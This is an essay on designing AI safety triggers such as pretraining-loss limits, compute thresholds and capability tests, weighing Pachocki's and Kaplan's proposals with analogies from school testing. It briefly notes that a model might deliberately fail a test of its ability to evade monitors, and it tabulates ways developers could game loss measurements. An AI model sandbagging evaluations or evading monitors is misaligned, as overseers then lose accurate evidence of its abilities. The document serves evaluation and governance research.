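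A dangerous capability that testing misses does the same damage whoever built the model. If small developers were exempt from testing, attackers could use their models, and would have more reason to as large companies' safeguards improved. California's Senate Bill 53 partly takes this risk, because only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework. The threshold spares small companies a burden they might not survive, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

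The earlier decision rule can take these losses into account, since it compares the harm from a false alarm (F) with the harm from a miss (M). With F at 5 and M at 100, safeguards were worth applying above a probability of about 0.048. If F is 10 for a small developer, because a false alarm would close the company and leave customers with less choice, the threshold rises to 10/110, or about 0.09. Society should then accept somewhat more risk before imposing the safeguards.

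Now suppose the developer plans to release the weights. It can't recall them if somebody discovers a danger later, so a miss might do three times as much harm. The limit falls to 10/310, or about 0.03, which is stricter than the large company's. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how releasing the weights can be a reason against the leniency that a developer's small size would otherwise support.

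Both arguments depend on which other models are available. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another prevents little harm, and M is small. A small developer well behind the leading models can often establish this cheaply by showing that its model does no better on standard question sets than one already in public use. The heavy costs then fall mainly on the few small or open developers whose models are close to the frontier, and an accurate test is worth more to them than an exemption.

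How much defenders lose depends largely on how the company runs its approval scheme. A two-day wait is an inconvenience, but a two-month wait could leave a known flaw open to attack. Companies that restrict access could publish how many defenders applied, how many they approved and how long each decision took, with separate figures for small organisations. Nobody can estimate this part of F without those figures, and publishing them would not help an attacker.

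## Judging a proposed trigger before it is adopted, and repairing a weak one

By the time researchers found the faults in school tests and fuel tests, governments had already attached rewards and fines to the results. A reviewer can look for such faults while a measure is still a proposal, by imagining a developer that wants a convenient number and doesn't care about the danger. The reviewer can then ask what would be the easiest way for this developer to change the number without changing the danger, which of its staff could do it, and how anyone else would notice.

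Almost any measure can be manipulated, so finding a way to do it isn't enough reason to reject a proposed trigger. How serious the weakness is depends on how hard it would be to exploit unnoticed. A manipulation that needs dozens of people and leaves records is less worrying than one that a single engineer could carry out in an afternoon.

### What pretraining loss measures

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that would depend partly on pretraining loss. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge quantity of text. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts unseen text at this stage, before later training, mainly reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions.

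At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(*p*) over the whole text

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In this case the perplexity would be 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both scales.

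*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a lower loss doesn't guarantee more right answers. Suppose two models each answer ten questions with two options. The first picks the right answer every time with 51% confidence, and its average loss is 0.67. The second picks the right answer nine times with 95% confidence, but on the tenth question it gives the right answer only 40% and gets it wrong. Its average loss is still lower, at 0.14.

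### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits" that would depend on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and the next limit would then apply. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), which also lists some of the losses that Pachocki disclosed:

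| Model | Loss on OpenAI's own code | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

He mainly argues that models soon get nearly everything right on tests of particular tasks, while loss has been measured on the same scale for years and has been an early sign of new abilities. He expects further important abilities to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but doesn't know which, and suspects that nobody may be testing for them.

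OpenAI could reach that range quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the slower rate and about five months at the faster one. At the faster rate, loss would fall from 0.72 to 0.70 in about seven weeks, so small measurement errors could matter. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured loss on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this.

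Pachocki himself named four weaknesses. Each company measures loss on its own data, and loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do. Training a model to reason makes it far more capable without lowering its loss. Nobody knows how low loss can go, and near that minimum a tiny drop might mean a large gain in ability.

### Kaplan's answer

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December and published his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises:

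- Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning.
- A developer can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the evaluation.
- A limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Kaplan illustrated the first drawback with OpenAI's models. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for general ability.

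| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss can indicate the least a model is likely to be capable of, but not the most. This suggests treating a very low loss as a reason to expect a capable model, without treating a high loss as evidence of safety. By contrast, most question sets for biological weapons help mainly to rule a danger out.

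Kaplan proposed three measures in place of a single limit on loss: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results for models that outsiders can't use. Kaplan's wording was milder than Faisal's headline, in which Anthropic says OpenAI's speed limit "Won't Work". He offered to collaborate on shared measures and wrote that a complete system would need to mitigate the drawbacks. Since Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", the two men disagree mostly about how much weight to give to loss.

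### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later training made the models far more capable. A limit on loss alone, set just below GPT-4's, would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the effect from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line that predicts each model's capability score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The ratio is 52%, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

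Ivanov has good reason to be unsure that his estimate would hold under a limit on pretraining. The models he studied came from developers who were free to improve both pretraining and the later stages of training. Under a limit, companies would move staff and computing into the later stages, which could make progress faster than he estimates. Progress could also be slower, if the later stages run out of easy gains without better pretraining.

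Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that under a perplexity limit, companies would keep finding better pretraining methods that the limit stopped them from using. If the limit later rose, or one company broke it, progress could catch up very quickly, and a thief could use the stored methods at any time. Larsen and colleagues still conclude that a limit would be worth having, though less so than other ways of slowing development, and they would prefer one that also restricts work on new pretraining methods.

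### How a developer could move the number

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability, and so never writes it, could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because Z does occur in text. Anybody would spot that, but a subtler version could be nearly as effective. If a model gave a probability of one in a million to a symbol that makes up 1% of the text, its loss would rise by about 0.13. That would take a model with a loss of 0.76 most of the way back to GPT-4's 0.91.

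| Low-cost action | Who could take it | How others might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stop pretraining above the limit and spend the savings on reinforcement learning | Whoever allocates computing | Capability scores rise while loss stays flat |
| Make the model bad at predicting a few symbols | A few pretraining engineers | Loss broken down by symbol, or a brief retraining that makes it fall at once |
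| Change how the software splits text into tokens | The engineers who prepare the data | An outsider recalculates loss per character |
| Choose test text that the model predicts badly | The staff who run the measurement | An outside body chooses the text |
| Call the last part of pretraining something else | Managers | Auditors read the training code and records |

Outsiders could deal with most of these with fairly little effort. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of test text, and Ivanov found that using code, web pages or a mixture made little difference to his results. The first action is much harder to stop because it isn't cheating. Companies already have commercial reasons to do more reinforcement learning, and a limit would add another.

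It would sometimes be hard to tell whether a change is gaming. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once because that works better, but doing so might also raise the model's loss. An auditor couldn't call this gaming without knowing the company's motive, so a limit would need rules for adjusting the measure when training methods change.

Pachocki's proposal contains a second measure, the milestone that would lift the limit. Every company held back by the limit would want to reach that milestone, so scores on it would tend to be too high. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't say who would decide.

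Kaplan's measures have weaknesses too. A company could lower its capability score through weak elicitation, but a low score would hurt sales because the company advertises the same abilities to customers. The score is therefore harder to depress than one for weapons knowledge, which customers don't ask about. A model might deliberately fail a test of its ability to evade monitors. Measuring AI's effect on research depends on internal data and on what the company counts as acceleration, and METR's dispute with Anthropic over a factor of 1.97 shows how little precision to expect.

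### What happened to thresholds for training compute

Governments have already tried a trigger of this kind. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows that it doesn't. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model.

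When EU lawmakers drafted the Act, the number made sense. Pretraining took 90–99% of the computing, and more of it reliably produced a more capable model, as Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind explain in a joint article. Later methods weakened that link:

- Reasoning training gives large gains for little computing. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions where GPT-4o scored 48%, probably with less than 10% more computing.
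- In distillation, a small model learns by imitating a large one. The rules usually count the small model's training but not the large one's.
- Models now write training data for other models. The EU counts this computing, while Biden's order didn't.
- Tools such as web search and coding software make a model more capable after training has ended.

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining and another tenth of that for reasoning training. The total, 8.8 × 10²⁴, is below the EU's threshold, but the model may be far more capable than an ordinary model above it. Caputo (2025) warned of this problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* while several governments were still writing their laws.

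The threshold can fail even if nobody games it, because companies want to use less computing anyway. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A regulator who watched only for models above 10²⁶ would have missed these models, including some that were among the most capable in the world.

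Compute still has practical advantages. A company plans it before training starts, so a regulator can act early, and auditors can check it afterwards and compare it across companies. Epoch AI suggests using it to choose which models to examine more closely, not to predict what they can do. Unlike compute, loss reflects better pretraining methods, but a company can disguise it more easily and can't know it for certain until it has paid for the training. Neither measure captures much of what reinforcement learning adds.

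### Repairs and what they cost

In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (2010), Daniel Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed building the audit into the main test by including questions that cover the same skills in forms teachers had not learned to expect. Pupils would answer both kinds of question in one sitting, so a difference in effort couldn't explain a gap between their scores on the two. For AI models, this design would also remove the cues that come with a separate test.

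A small audit is imprecise. Suppose a model scores 41% on 240 familiar questions and 60% on 60 new ones. The gap is 19 points, but the margin of error is 14 points. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 150 new questions instead of 60. An expert has to write each new question, and it becomes familiar after a few uses.

In *Pay for Percentile* (2012), Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal propose using one test for incentives and another for measurement. Schools pay teachers according to how their pupils rank against similar pupils elsewhere on the first test. Because ranks don't need a common scale from year to year, officials can write a new test each time, which makes old papers much less useful for coaching. The second test doesn't affect pay and tracks progress over the years. In a trial in 216 schools in western China, which Prashant Loyalka and colleagues reported in *Pay by Design*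 (2019), teachers under this pay scheme got better results than those under simpler schemes. The trial didn't examine whether the second test stays accurate.

Ranking AI models can't show whether the best of them is dangerous. But AI evaluators, unlike schools, can give last year's model this year's test. They could write new tasks for every evaluation and check whether the new model beats an older one that laboratory trials had cleared. Keeping a second test free of consequences would be harder, because nobody could ignore a result showing that a model could help make a weapon. An outside body could instead use the second test to check the main one, for example by publishing the average gap between their results across all developers once a year.

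Secret or changing tasks protect against leaked answers and narrow training, as the fresh problems in arithmetic and cybersecurity showed. But outsiders can't check a secret test for faults, and running its questions on a company's computers may reveal them to the company. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests measuring models on unsolved problems, which have no answers to leak. A success would be informative, but evaluators would learn little from a failure because the problem might be impossible.

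When a trigger uses several measures, the rule for combining them matters as much as the choice of measures. Suppose three independent tests each catch 70% of dangerous models and clear 90% of harmless ones.

| Safeguards apply if a model fails | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 97% | 73% |
| All three | 34% | 99.9% |

If safeguards apply only when a model fails all three tests, a developer can avoid them by changing whichever score is easiest to change. If failing any one test is enough, the developer has to change all three scores, but false alarms become more common. Real tests also tend to miss the same models, so the gain would be smaller than in the table. A 2015 law has required American schools to report at least one measure besides test scores and graduation rates, but state scores have still risen faster than national ones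 since then. Most of each school's rating came from tests, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

Meters now record how much fuel European cars burn on the road, a strong precedent for measuring AI models after release. A company could count attempts at misuse, test new jailbreaks as they appear, and track how well its model does legitimate work that needs the same skills. But harm may occur before these measurements are made, which matters most for open-weight models.

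A written safety argument replaces the single score with a case that the model is safe enough, with evidence for each step. It can cover dangers that no test measures, and critics can challenge individual steps, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. But Larsen and colleagues think a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a limit on perplexity, because the promise contains no concrete number.

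A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed dangers that a careful study would have found. A safety argument therefore needs a reader who can reject it and has no stake in approving it.

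| Repair | Furthest use elsewhere | Use for AI thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Audit questions in the main test | Pilot studies with New York State's maths tests | Proposal |
| Separate tests for incentives and measurement | Field trials of the pay scheme, while NAEP tracks progress nationally | Proposal |
| Secret or changing tasks | Routine in college admission tests | In use for some evaluations, including Astra's |
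| Several measures | All American states | Companies already weigh several by judgement, while Kaplan's set is a proposal |
| Measurement after release | Millions of European cars | Companies monitor use, but few thresholds depend on it |
| Written safety argument | British offshore oil and military aviation | Anthropic publishes risk reports, and OpenAI is drafting a requirement |

### A worked review

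Suppose four companies ask a reviewer whether to adopt a trigger they have proposed. The trigger is meant to guard against a model that could do AI research for days without supervision and evade its monitors. Each company would measure its models' pretraining loss on its own code, and only models with a loss of 0.72 or lower would have to run on isolated servers with close monitoring. The figures are invented.

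The reviewer first applies the trigger to 40 older models. Expert trials have since shown that 10 of them had the dangerous abilities. The trigger would have flagged 4 of those 10 and 1 of the 30 harmless models. It would have exempted the other 35, of which 6 (17%) were dangerous.

The companies agree that a miss does 40 units of harm and a false alarm 3, so they should monitor any model with more than a 3/43 chance of being dangerous, or about 7%. By that standard, a loss below 0.72 justifies monitoring, since 4 of the 5 flagged models were dangerous, but a loss above 0.72 doesn't justify an exemption.

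The reviewer then finds that all 6 missed models had unusually long reinforcement learning, which a company could also extend to avoid the trigger. The proposed repair is a second test that gives each finished model new research tasks every time. Failing either test would lead to monitoring. On the older models, the second test catches 5 of the 6 misses and wrongly flags 4 additional harmless models.

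| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed trigger | 6 | 1 | 243 |
| Monitor every model | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Repaired trigger | 1 | 5 | 55 |

The original trigger would be much worse than monitoring everything. The repaired one exempts 26 models, 1 of which (about 4%) is dangerous. It saves 35 units across 40 models, so it is worth having only if the testing costs less than about 0.9 units per model.

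The older models' developers had no reason to distort their models' loss, but future developers would. The reviewer therefore repeats the calculation, assuming that companies learn to keep every model's loss above 0.72. The second test alone catches 8 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly flags 4 harmless ones. Of the 28 models it exempts, 2 are dangerous, which is 7.1% and just over the limit. The total cost rises to 92, slightly more than that of monitoring everything.

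The reviewer decides to repair the trigger rather than adopt it as proposed. An outside body should choose the text, measure the loss per character and check it symbol by symbol. A model should be exempt only if it passes both tests. Until that body is in place, the companies should monitor every model. After a year, outside experts should test a random sample of the exempted models. If more than 7% are found to be dangerous, the companies should retire the trigger and go back to monitoring every model.
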